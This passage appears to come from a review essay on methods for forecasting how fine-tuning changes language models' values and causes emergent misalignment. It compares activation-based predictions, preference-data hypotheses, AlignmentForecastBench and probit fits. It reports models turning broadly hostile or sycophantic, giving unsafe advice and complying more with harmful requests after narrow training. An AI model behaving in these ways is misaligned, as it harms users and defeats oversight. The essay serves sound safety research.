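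To measure the effects, they wrote 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions, and had a language model score how far each trained model's response followed each value. If a model follows value B at a rate a before training on value A, and a′ afterwards, the effect of A on B is

G(A, B) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the rate rises or stays the same,

G(A, B) = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

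A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 1 and counts as 0.25, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 counts as −0.25. The side effects were substantial. In the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, they averaged 0.18 in size, compared with 0.33 for the value being trained.

The predictions come from comparing representations of the values. For each value, the starting model first writes answers that support it and answers that oppose it. Liu and colleagues turn these into a representation in three ways that use the model's internals:

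- A persona vector is the average of the activations on supporting answers minus the average on opposing ones.
- A gradient representation estimates which way training would push the activations. For each pair of answers, it takes the gradient of the DPO loss, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as each activation changes, and averages it over the pairs.
- A weight representation requires two short training runs, one on the supporting answers and one on the opposing answers. It is the difference between the two resulting sets of weights.

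The third uses short training runs, so it is not strictly a reading of the starting model, though those runs use generic answers rather than the data whose effect is being predicted. With any of the three, the prediction for A and B is the cosine similarity of their representations. The more similar they are, the more training on A should strengthen B.

A cosine and a value of G are in different units, so Liu and colleagues compare only their order. They rank all the pairs of values by similarity, rank them again by G, and compute Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

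ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a forecaster ranks five side effects 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and they turn out to rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Four of the items are off by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and a random one about 0.

Across all the models and both training methods, the best representations built from activations reached a ρ of about 0.45, while comparing short written descriptions of the values gave 0.05. Suppose we pick two side effects at random and guess that the one whose pair of values is more similar has the larger G. If similarity and G were both normally distributed, this guess would be right about 65% of the time with a ρ of 0.45 and about 52% of the time with a ρ of 0.05.

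No method that predicts these effects from similarity could reach a perfect score of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling at 0.89 by comparing each table of effects with a symmetric version of itself.

Liu and colleagues made these predictions almost without using the outcomes. They fitted no formula to G. For the smaller models, they tested where the persona vector steered the model most strongly and chose that layer, then used the same relative depth in the larger models. The choice of layer hardly mattered, because similarities computed at different layers had an average correlation above 0.9 with those at the chosen one. They did pick the best of several representations after seeing the results, but they had only a handful to choose from and the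 correlation recurs in all eight combinations of model and method, so this selection can't explain much of it.

The comparison with written descriptions exaggerates what the model's internals contribute, because a persona vector draws on hundreds of example answers while a description is a single phrase. When Liu and colleagues gave the same text-comparison model the example answers, its correlation rose substantially. The activation methods were still significantly better, so reading the model's activations helped, but part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.45 comes from having examples of the behaviour.

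In the same data, the side effects in one model were a much better predictor of those in another, with a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same. Someone who had already trained an Olmo model on each value could have used its side effects to predict Qwen's far more accurately than any persona vector did. Some of that agreement comes from using the same data and scenarios for every model, and somebody has to do the first set of training runs. But a company that trains a new model every few months has usually done such runs already. The correlation between the two training methods was lower, between 0.58 and 0.69.

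The approach is also hard to apply to a new dataset because its input is the name of a value, not the data. Two datasets that teach the same value would get the same forecast. Liu and colleagues tried building the representations from the actual DPO training pairs. This made the predictions significantly worse for gradients and only slightly better for persona vectors, an improvement that could have been chance. They suggest that the generic answers show a clearer contrast. But using generic answers requires knowing what the dataset teaches, and nobody knew that for the insecure code. Someone who labelled it "writes code with security holes" would have had to guess that the relevant label was closer to malice. All 66 values in the study were also supposed to be desirable, and it included no dataset known to cause emergent misalignment.

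A second experiment applied the persona vectors to lists of values. Liu and colleagues defined a list's coherence as the average similarity between its members, and expected models trained on coherent lists to hold to them more firmly. They trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 lists of six values each. To test a model, they inserted into the conversation a reply that violated one of its values, presented it as the model's own, and had the user ask for more. Models trained on more coherent lists returned to their values more often (ρ = 0.43). When coherence was computed from written descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance.

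The selection of the lists slightly favors the persona vectors. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random lists and chose 16 from each of four bands of persona coherence, so very coherent and very incoherent lists were much more common than in a random sample. Spreading out a predictor in this way usually raises its correlation with the outcome, an advantage the written descriptions did not have.

### A regression fitted to the outcomes

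Of the four studies, only *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* predicts scores for broadly misaligned models. It uses activations from before fine-tuning, but because of its procedure, its predictions are not forecasts.

The researchers ran each test question i through the starting model and recorded its activations aᵢ. They chose 150 random directions dⱼ and computed, for each question and direction,

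xᵢⱼ = (aᵢ · dⱼ)²

This gives 150 numbers per question, with no named trait behind any of them. After fine-tuning, a language model scored the answers to each question from 0 to 100 for harmlessness. The researchers then looked for weights wⱼ that would turn the 150 numbers into the score yᵢ. They used Lasso regression, which minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. Without it, the regression would fit a lot of noise, because it has 150 inputs and as few as 320 questions.

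They fitted the weights on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The usual measure of success is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the average)

An R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average score for every question, and 1 is perfect. R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. It was highest for a model trained on risky financial advice, where the typical error fell from 24.1 points to 16.4. For a model trained on insecure code, R² was between 0.22 and 0.38, depending on whether the researchers used representations from the starting model or its pretrained predecessor, and whether they took the last token or averaged over the prompt. When they shuffled the scores and refitted the regression 200 times, no shuffled version did as well, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

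But fitting the regression requires the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores. It predicts how the model will answer one question from how the same model answered others, so a developer could fit it only after fine-tuning the model and scoring hundreds of its answers. In the terms used earlier, this is accommodation with a held-out check. The check is valid and rules out simple overfitting to the questions, but it holds out only questions.

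The training data don't enter the formula either. Before any fitting, insecure code and secure code would give identical inputs, because the activations come only from the test questions. Only the scores carry information about how the data changed the model. The paper also acknowledges that the starting model alone doesn't determine the scores, since a question's score can change substantially depending on which narrow dataset the model is trained on.

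Two of the three regressions concern the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the same 320 questions, once after training on risky financial advice and once after training on insecure code. The weights fitted to the finance scores could therefore have been tested on the code scores. Success would have shown that some questions are vulnerable regardless of the narrow dataset, which would help a developer decide which questions to ask the model, but it wouldn't have shown which datasets are dangerous.

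The regression may also have picked up ordinary differences between the questions' subjects. The 320 questions come from a benchmark about harm, and some subjects presumably draw worse answers than others from almost any model. The slides compare the regression's error only with the error from guessing the average. A fairer comparison would be with a regression on the text of the questions, or on scores from a copy of the model trained on harmless data.

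A separate analysis in the same study does use the training data. For each test question, the researchers measured how much of its activation in the starting model lies within the main directions along which the training prompts vary. At layer 32, this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how closely the shift in the question's activations during fine-tuning resembled the shift for the training prompts, compared with 3% for random directions. At the final layer it accounted for only 26%, so a forecaster would have needed to know in advance which layer to use.

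This predicts a change in activations, which may or may not make the answers worse. Like the distance measure of Li and colleagues, it does not use the assistant's answers in the training data.

### Hypotheses from preference data

So far, someone has had to name a behaviour before forecasting it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to identify behaviours from preference data, in which each example has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Anything that distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones is something the model might learn, even if nobody meant to teach it.

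The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow instructions, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations at layer 24. Single features are often too narrow to correspond to a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. They sorted the preference examples by which feature groups appear in the answers, ignoring whether an answer was chosen or rejected, because sorting by chosen answers would have built the result into the categories.

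For each example i and feature group m, they then computed a number uᵢₘ, which is positive if the features appear more in the chosen answer and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. The score for feature group m in a set of examples k is

Δₖₘ = (average of uᵢₘ inside k) − (average of uᵢₘ outside k)

Subtracting the outside average removes effects common to the whole dataset. For instance, chosen answers may be longer in general and so activate more features of every kind. Bhalla and colleagues kept a score only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data. A second version of the method sorts the examples by their prompts instead, to find habits that a model would learn from the data only for certain situations.

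GPT-5-mini wrote a description of each group from sample texts, and the researchers also read examples. The output is a ranked list of hypotheses, for example, that training will make the model refuse less often.

To check the list, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO on Dolci, a public preference dataset. They measured how much each feature group changed between the model's answers before and after training, and compared this with the change predicted from the data. R² was 0.9 for the first version of the method and 0.58 for the version based on prompts. They attribute the lower figure to the small size of the groups of similar prompts, each of which often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

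Some of the hypotheses also held up in direct tests of behaviour. The data suggested that refusals of unsafe requests would change, and the trained model did score worse on safety. In one example, it added disclaimers but complied with a request that the earlier model had refused. The prompt-based version of the method identified stranger habits that few people would have thought to test for, and all of them became more common after training. The model agreed more readily with users' speculative physics and put more links into answers on sensitive subjects.

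The scores used nothing from the trained model, and an R² of 0.9 is by far the highest in these studies. But this problem was easier than predicting emergent misalignment. The check used answers to prompts from Dolci itself, and DPO trains the model to prefer the chosen answers to those prompts. If DPO works at all, the features of chosen answers should become more common there. Emergent misalignment is puzzling because the change appears on subjects that the data never mention. The decline in safety is closer to that, though the researchers traced it to the preferred answers in the data.

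The same autoencoder also produced both the prediction and the measurement, so a change that its features don't capture would be missing from both and would not lower R². This makes the behavioural tests more convincing, but a few confirmed examples don't give a success rate. A developer with a ranked list of hypotheses needs to know how many of the top fifty turn out to be true.

The insecure code dataset has only one answer per request, so applying the method to it would require a second set of answers for contrast. The secure version would be a natural choice. The features that distinguish the two would probably concern security holes, and perhaps deceit, if the autoencoder has a deceit feature that responds to code. Someone would still have to guess that the model would also be deceitful in conversations unrelated to code, such as ones about dinner parties.

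### Which of these results are forecasts

The table compares the four methods on the points that decide whether a result counts as a forecast.

| Method | Fitted on outcomes? | Choices made by the researchers | What it predicts well | Data known to cause emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the data's average | Not directly, but the rule for α is unclear | Target behaviour, α, threshold | Direction in most cases, size in a few | Insecure code, tested only with jailbreaks |
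| Similarity of value representations | No | Values, and a layer chosen by steering tests | Ranking, moderately | None |
| Regression on activations | Yes, on scores from the same trained model | Layer, tokens to read | Scores on further questions, in part | Insecure code and risky financial advice |
| Hypotheses from preference data | No | Layer, feature groups, hypotheses to test | Direction and relative size of feature changes | None |

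The experiment with 64 lists of values comes closest to a strict forecast. Liu and colleagues must have computed each list's coherence before training on it, because they used coherence to select the lists. They had also already chosen persona vectors for a different purpose, and their hypothesis predicted a direction that the results could have contradicted. Their predictions for single values also have the form of a forecast, since they computed the similarities without using any outcomes, but they chose the best representation after seeing the outcomes. Both results concern only rank order, so a developer could use them to decide which side effects to check first, but not to tell whether any will be large enough to matter.

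The preference-data hypotheses are also forecasts of what a model will do on prompts like those it trained on, though they rest on one main dataset and one starting model. The predictions from adding the data's average are harder to classify as forecasts. They use only information available before training, and the evidence suggests that they were not deliberately matched to outcomes. But without knowing how to set α and the threshold for a new task, another team with the same model and data might not get the same numbers. Until both values are fixed in advance, a successful prediction could partly depend on how they were chosen.

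The regression, which was fitted to observed results, is the only one of the four methods tested on broad misalignment of the kind Betley and colleagues found, and that test included no harmless dataset for comparison. The most informative test of the three methods that could be used before training would compare the insecure code dataset with its educational control, which differs only in the users' requests, but none of the studies did this.

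## Held-out tests and the simple rivals a forecast must beat

The results for insecure code and its educational control are public, so a convincing test of a forecasting method needs held-out cases, which played no part in building it. The conclusions such a test supports depend on what the researchers held out and on how well a much simpler method would have done on the same cases.

### What to hold out

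Researchers usually test a predictive method with a random split, fitting it on perhaps 80% of the cases and scoring it on the rest. This works badly for fine-tuning because many cases share the same dataset. If a study covers 17 models and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, each dataset produces up to 17 × 16 = 272 cases, and about 218 of them will land in the fitting set. A method could score well on the other 54 just by fitting the dataset's overall tendency to cause misbehaviour, which wouldn't help it predict the effects of a new dataset.

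Test questions are the easiest thing to hold out properly, as was done for the regression in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* This detects overfitting to noise in particular questions, but the method is still fitted using information about how the data changed the model.

Holding out whole datasets removes that leak, as long as close variants count as one dataset. If a mixture with 10% bad examples is in the fitting set and the 25% version is in the test set, the forecaster only has to guess that more bad data makes the model worse.

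Developers mostly want forecasts for their newest model, which is usually stronger than any model whose results they already have. A random split would put stronger and weaker models in both the fitting and test sets, so the test should hold out the strongest. Related models are also a problem, because GPT-4.1 presumably responds to training more like GPT-4.1 mini than like a Llama model.

Some kinds of misbehaviour appear after fine-tuning far more often than others, and a forecaster with past results can use those rates to make predictions. If the test holds out behaviours, the forecaster has no past results for the behaviour being predicted. This is closer to the position of someone looking at the insecure code in January 2025, although the forecaster would still be told the behaviour's name.

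A test can also hold out a training method. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show particular traits, using both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. They then measured the side effects on other traits. The side effects of the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.42, so a forecaster fitted to one method could easily be wrong about the other.

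### AlignmentForecastBench

The largest test of forecasts so far is AlignmentForecastBench, which Chen and colleagues built from more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Each question asks whether a particular model will develop a particular failure mode after being fine-tuned on a particular dataset. Ten of the datasets each teach one fault in one subject, such as sycophancy in business advice. GPT-5 screened their examples and kept only those that a safety reviewer would be unlikely to flag. Six datasets contain sound answers to factual questions. The other 16 come from two public collections of ordinary training data, and most of these have bad examples mixed in at rates of 10% to 50%. None of the 32 is an insecure-code dataset.

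Chen and colleagues fit their forecaster on the 12 weaker models and test it on the five strongest, using nine datasets that it has not seen. In all 426 test cases, both the model and the dataset are new to the forecaster.

The split is strict, but the 426 cases are not all independent, because they come from only 27 fine-tuned models, each scored on up to 16 failure modes. Six of the nine datasets are versions of one collection, UltraChat. All but one of the five test models, DeepSeek-V3.1, also have a smaller relative among the 12. This is realistic, since a developer would normally have results from smaller relatives, but it makes the test easier than one on an unfamiliar family of models. All 16 failure modes appear on both sides of the split, and all the training is supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

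### How the benchmark decides that a behaviour has emerged

Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned answer. In one, a user asks whether putting their entire savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the sycophantic answer is that their instinct is spot on. The model answers each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after.

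To count as emerged, the rise in misaligned choices has to be both statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause. The second condition is needed because, with 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. The rise must exceed this floor:

floor = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change that the six factual datasets cause in the same model. Chen and colleagues choose K for each model so that harmless datasets held out from this calculation exceed the floor at most 5% of the time. Suppose that harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that K is 2. The floor is then 1.4 points, so a rise from 3% to 4% would not count, but a rise from 3% to 6% would.

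Some of the positives are therefore small. In 15% of the emerged cases from datasets with bad examples, the rise is less than one percentage point, far smaller than the rise insecure code caused in GPT-4o. Other positives are just behavior the model was trained on, such as more sycophancy after training on sycophantic advice. Forecasting these correctly is useful but has little to do with emergent misalignment.

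The test also had a small leak, because one of its factual datasets, on health, was also used to set the floors. Chen and colleagues recalculated the floors without it, which changed 8 of the 426 outcomes and barely affected the results.

### Ranking, calibration and squared error

A forecaster can be good at ranking cases by risk and still give poor probabilities, so the benchmark uses more than one score.

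AUROC measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure mode emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, so there are 95 × 331 = 31,445 pairs to compare. An AUROC of 0.8 means the forecaster put about 25,000 of them in the right order.

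Forecasts are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance should turn out positive. This is a weak requirement by itself, because a forecaster who always states the overall frequency is well calibrated but can't tell any two cases apart. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that calibration can even penalise useful forecasts.

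The Brier score is the average squared error, where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 and a forecast of 0.02 scores 0.96. Somebody who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and it is tempting to treat that as the score to beat. But when events are uncommon, a constant forecast can do much better. If a fraction q of the cases are positive, the best constant forecast is q itself, which scores

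q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

In the benchmark, q is 95/426, or about 22%, so the constant forecast scores 0.223 × 0.777 = 0.173. A forecaster wouldn't know the exact frequency in the test cases beforehand, but using the fitting set's frequency of 24.6% as the constant gives almost the same score, 0.174.

### Results on the benchmark

Language models did badly when Chen and colleagues simply showed them 100 training examples and asked for a probability. The AUROCs of the 17 frontier models ranged from about 0.48 to 0.65, with Claude Opus 4.6 the best. Their own forecaster reached 0.801. It reads the text of the training data and uses no activations, and it combines four signals:

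- the base rate, or how often the failure mode emerged in the fitting cases
- coherence, a language model's rating of how consistently the data push towards this failure mode
- spillover, the highest coherence rating that the dataset received for any of the failure modes
- susceptibility, or how often the model picked the misaligned answer before fine-tuning

To get the two ratings, GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report, which another language model then scores. A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where

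s = −1.97 + 0.96 (base rate) − 0.50 (coherence) + 2.40 (spillover) − 0.19 (susceptibility)

and each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. A case that is average in every respect gets a probability of 12%. If the dataset is one standard deviation worse on both coherence and spillover, the probability rises to 48%. The negative weight on coherence looks odd, but coherence and spillover are almost the same number (their correlation is 0.97), and leaving coherence out makes no difference.

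The table compares this forecaster with simpler ones. The last column is the reduction in the Brier score relative to the constant forecast.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Gain over the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 22% | 0.500 | 0.173 | – |
| Base rate alone | 0.713 | 0.153 | 12% |
| Base rate and susceptibility, without reading the data | 0.736 | 0.148 | 15% |
| Inkling, an open language model trained on the fitting cases | 0.682 | 0.165 | 5% |
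| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −19% |
| Four-signal forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 | 23% |
| Four signals minus the base rate | 0.655 | 0.165 | 5% |

The full forecaster improves on a constant forecast by between a fifth and a quarter, which is a real but modest gain. Much of that gain comes from knowing which failure modes are common, since the base rate alone ranks cases better than any of the 17 prompted models did. The full forecaster's Brier score is only about a tenth lower than that of the best forecaster that doesn't read the data.

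GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression when given the same four signals, but its probabilities scored worse than a constant forecast would have. The comparison with the regression is a little unfair to the language model, because the prompt explained the rule for emergence without giving the numerical floor, while the regression learned from outcomes that already reflected that floor.

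Reading the data helps a developer who is worried about one failure mode, such as deception, work out which of several datasets will cause it. The base rate is useless here because it is the same for every dataset. Within a single failure mode, reading the data raises the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80. It doesn't help a developer who has already chosen a dataset predict which failure modes will emerge and in which models, since the AUROC for that question is 0.84 with or without the data. Chen and colleagues accept that their forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is and is little help in predicting how a particular model will respond to it.

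The last row of the table gives some idea of how the forecaster would do on a behaviour with no track record. Without a base rate, it is only slightly better than a constant. This isn't a proper test of unfamiliar behaviours, because the other weights were still fitted to all 16 behaviours. Chen and colleagues suggest withholding some failure modes in future work. They also suggest asking whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all, which is closer to the problem that insecure code posed.

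The choice of model for combining the signals shows why it was worth holding out strong models. On new datasets but familiar models, more flexible methods reached an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. On the stronger models they managed only 0.74 to 0.77, while logistic regression got 0.79. A researcher who had held out only datasets would have picked the wrong method and expected far too much of it. (The datasets differed as well, so the new models may not account for the whole drop.)

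The published margin of error is about 0.03 either way, but it was calculated as if the 426 cases were independent. When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 random choices of which models and datasets to hold out, the AUROC varied between 0.71 and 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster beat chance every time, but how well it will do on the next few datasets is much less certain.

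All these results concern multiple-choice answers, which may not match what a model does in conversation. Chen and colleagues also tested conversations, after using their signals to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat and training GPT-4.1 on the rest. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model holds long conversations with the model being tested and a judge rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour is from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations, the average was 2.82 for the original model, 2.95 after training on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data. The last two are statistically indistinguishable. The audit tested the filtering, so it doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, but it gives no evidence that they carry over to open-ended behaviour. On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 did better when the researchers removed the same number of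 examples at random than when they removed the ones their signals flagged.

### Trying it on another model, or in a prompt

A developer can also train a smaller model on the same data and see the effects. Chen and colleagues gave three prompted language models a table of results from weaker models trained on the dataset in question. The prompted models' AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table.

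Hunter and colleagues compared more of these simple methods. They fine-tuned models on 50 examples of a trait such as cooperation or risk-taking and measured the change in each of 23 other traits. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the observed side effects.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
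| Telling the model to show the trait, with no training | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, at its best | 0.35 |
| Training on data that teach nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Known correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

The third row is the most awkward rival for anybody with a sophisticated method. Its forecast is that the model will drift as it did on average in the other runs, whatever trait is being trained. This works because much of the change is unrelated to the target trait. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, tended to move back towards its base model. A tool that appears to foresee a dataset's effects may be detecting only this drift, and researchers can't tell unless they compare it with the average run.

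The instruction in the second row takes little compute and needs only the starting model. A researcher tells the model, for example, to be more risk-seeking and checks what else changes. An activation-based forecast of side effects should at least beat this method. But to write the instruction, the researcher has to know which trait the data teach. Showing the model eight examples instead avoids this problem. For the Qwen base model, this predicted the effects of fine-tuning well, with a correlation of 0.67, but for the chat version of the same model the correlation was only 0.16.

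These figures come from one run per trait and method. Hunter and colleagues also note that some traits are related by definition, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, so not every side effect in the study is surprising. One surprising effect was that training on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

### The probit line

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity in how far bad behaviour spreads. They trained five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave answers of the same kind in that subject and in others, such as home repairs. Within each pair of subjects, the two rates followed nearly the same line for all five models and a wide range of training settings, once the researchers had transformed them:

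Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so differences near 0% and 100% count for more. In this example, the slope β is 0.6, which is typical of the reported results for medicine and home repairs, and α is −0.5, an invented value. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time is then predicted to give unsafe repair advice 31% of the time. If it gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, the prediction for repairs is 61%.

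Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line on unfamiliar models by fitting it to four of the five models and predicting the rates of the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe answers and 0.94 for sycophantic ones. Leaving out one model family at a time gave similar figures, 0.65 and 0.92. But in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, R² was negative, which means guessing the new model's average rate every time would have been more accurate.

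The gap between R² values of 0.67 and 0.94 is misleading, because the typical error was almost the same, at 10.1 percentage points for unsafe answers and 9.9 for sycophantic ones. R² compares the errors with how much the answer rates vary, so it can differ a lot between cases with similar errors. In the worst case, R² was −6.81 although the typical error was only 14.3 points. The answer rates varied widely overall because the learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁸, at which a model presumably learns almost nothing, to 10⁻². Part of the good fit may arise just because a model that has barely changed in one subject has barely changed in another.

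The forecast for sycophancy also has a simple rival, which is to assume that the model will be as sycophantic about finance as about law. The fitted line is close to the one on which the two rates are equal, so this assumption would have predicted nearly as well without any fitting.

With the line, a developer can estimate a trained model's rate in another subject from its rate in the training subject, without running the second test. This isn't a forecast in the sense used here, because the developer can measure the rate in the training subject only after fine-tuning. It is closest to detection of a behaviour that somebody has already named. If the developer decides in advance how thoroughly to train, the line could give a conditional forecast, such as that a model that reaches 90% in medicine will be at about 61% in home repairs.

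Even then, the line has to be fitted to other models trained on the same data. Mukherjee and colleagues held out models but not datasets or behaviours, and a new dataset would presumably need a new line. Changing the training method can also make the line inaccurate. When they updated only the last three layers, unsafe advice spread less to other subjects than when they updated only the first three. Among pairs of runs with about the same rate of unsafe advice in the training subject, at least 50%, the median difference in the other subjects was 28 percentage points.

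The behaviour is also milder than the kind Betley and colleagues found. When Mukherjee and colleagues rescored 547,156 answers using the original study's criteria, the share counted as bad fell from 25.4% to 4.3%, although the slope of the line stayed much the same. Bad repair advice is fairly close to the bad medical advice the model was trained on, and the study did not test for anything like a wish to rule over humans.

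### Asking the model itself

There is little sign so far that models have private knowledge of how training would change them. When Chen and colleagues had each test model forecast its own fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. They point out that the test models are weaker than frontier models, so these models may just be poor forecasters in general. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, models correctly predicted the direction of their own side effects 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 predicted it correctly 64% of the time without any inside knowledge of those models.

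Training a model to forecast the effects of fine-tuning might bring out an ability that prompting doesn't. In a preliminary experiment, researchers fine-tuned copies of a model, each on one of 100 small datasets of slightly harmful advice. Each dataset covered a different subject, and the researchers recorded how the copies answered questions on the other subjects. They then trained the original model to produce a copy's answers after seeing only a few examples from that copy's dataset. On subjects held out from this training, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters estimated the harmfulness of the copies' answers more accurately than simple rivals, including one that ignored which dataset a copy had trained on. A model with 0.5 billion parameters was less accurate than that rival, apparently because fine-tuning had barely changed its copies.

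However, all the subjects belonged to the same family, and the researchers conceded that a person who had seen a few examples could guess the pattern. They wanted to test the method on surprising effects but could not reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters. So the method has not been tested on the kind of case that would show whether it could have foreseen emergent misalignment.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to predict their own present behaviour made them much better at it but also changed the behaviour. In one test, part of what looked like self-knowledge arose because the model had become more typical, which also made the average behaviour of a group of models a better predictor of it. The same could happen with forecasts of fine-tuning. A model trained to forecast is no longer the one the developer meant to fine-tune, so the fair test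 is whether its forecasts hold when the original model is fine-tuned.

### Forecasters that have read about the effect

Testing language models on past results introduces another source of leakage, because their training data may describe those results. Paleka and colleagues discuss this problem for forecasts of world events, where researchers often ask a model to predict something that has already happened. Relying on a model's stated knowledge cutoff is a poor safeguard. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the prompt told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date in mid-November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had discussed a visit in October, but nobody can be sure.

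According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore what it learned after the cutoff doesn't work, because language models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before then.

A forecasting model may have learned a particular result about emergent misalignment, for instance that training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile to humans. A question about insecure code then tests recall. Or the model may have learned only the general lesson that training on subtly bad data can produce a broadly bad character. Most of the datasets in AlignmentForecastBench were new, so the forecasters are unlikely to have memorized the outcomes, but they could have learned the general lesson.

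Like the prompt that listed four drivers of emergent misalignment, the four-signal forecaster relies on findings that nobody had in January 2025. Chen and colleagues included the spillover signal because earlier work had found that a broad misaligned persona drives the effect, and this signal has the largest weight in the regression.

The frontier models were released after emergent misalignment was discovered and had very probably been trained on text about it, yet their forecasts were poor. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 various theories of how training generalizes, but none clearly improved its forecasts over letting it use its own judgement.

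The wording of a question can leak the answer even to a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject. Paleka and colleagues describe forecasting questions that a language model wrote from later news reports. One asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. Asking whether a model trained on insecure code will praise Hitler has the same problem. AlignmentForecastBench largely avoids it by pairing every failure mode with every fine-tuned model, whether or not anything went wrong, except where a provider's content filter blocked the questions.

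Paleka and colleagues recommend relying on a model's release date, since a model can't have been trained on anything published after its weights were fixed. A language model released before February 2025 could make a fair forecast about insecure code, as long as it had no access to a search engine and its prompt contained no hints about the result. But a failed forecast would be hard to interpret, because models from that time were also weaker at reasoning about a dataset.

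## Registered predictions and prediction challenges

Preregistration and prediction challenges both rely on the fact that no person or language model can have read about a result that doesn't exist yet. To preregister a study, researchers record and date their prediction and method of analysis before the data exist or before they have looked at them. In a prediction challenge, an organiser asks several teams the same questions, collects their answers by a deadline, and scores them once the outcomes are known.

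In a held-out test such as AlignmentForecastBench, the people who build the method usually have the outcomes too, so readers must trust that they didn't look. Publishing a dated prediction lets outsiders check that it came before the outcome, and fixing the analysis in advance stops anyone from picking the one analysis in 600 that happened to work. ML Safety Newsletter's *Prophet Arena*, which describes a contest in forecasting world events, says overfitting is impossible there because the events haven't happened yet. This is true of each event, but in a contest with several rounds, teams can still tune their methods too closely to the earlier ones.

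### Ways to register a prediction and learn little

A dated prediction is stronger evidence when someone other than the researchers keeps the record. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relies on timestamps and SHA-256 hashes, which it states are "local records, not a third-party registry". A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. A published hash can therefore show that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. If the hash was only ever stored on the researchers' own computers, they could have replaced both the file and the hash.

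A dated prediction can still be vague, and forecasters can improve their record by making their predictions more general. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), graders who didn't know the outcomes rated how general each of 832 forecasts was. Later research matched 41% of the most general forecasts but only 21% of the most specific ones.

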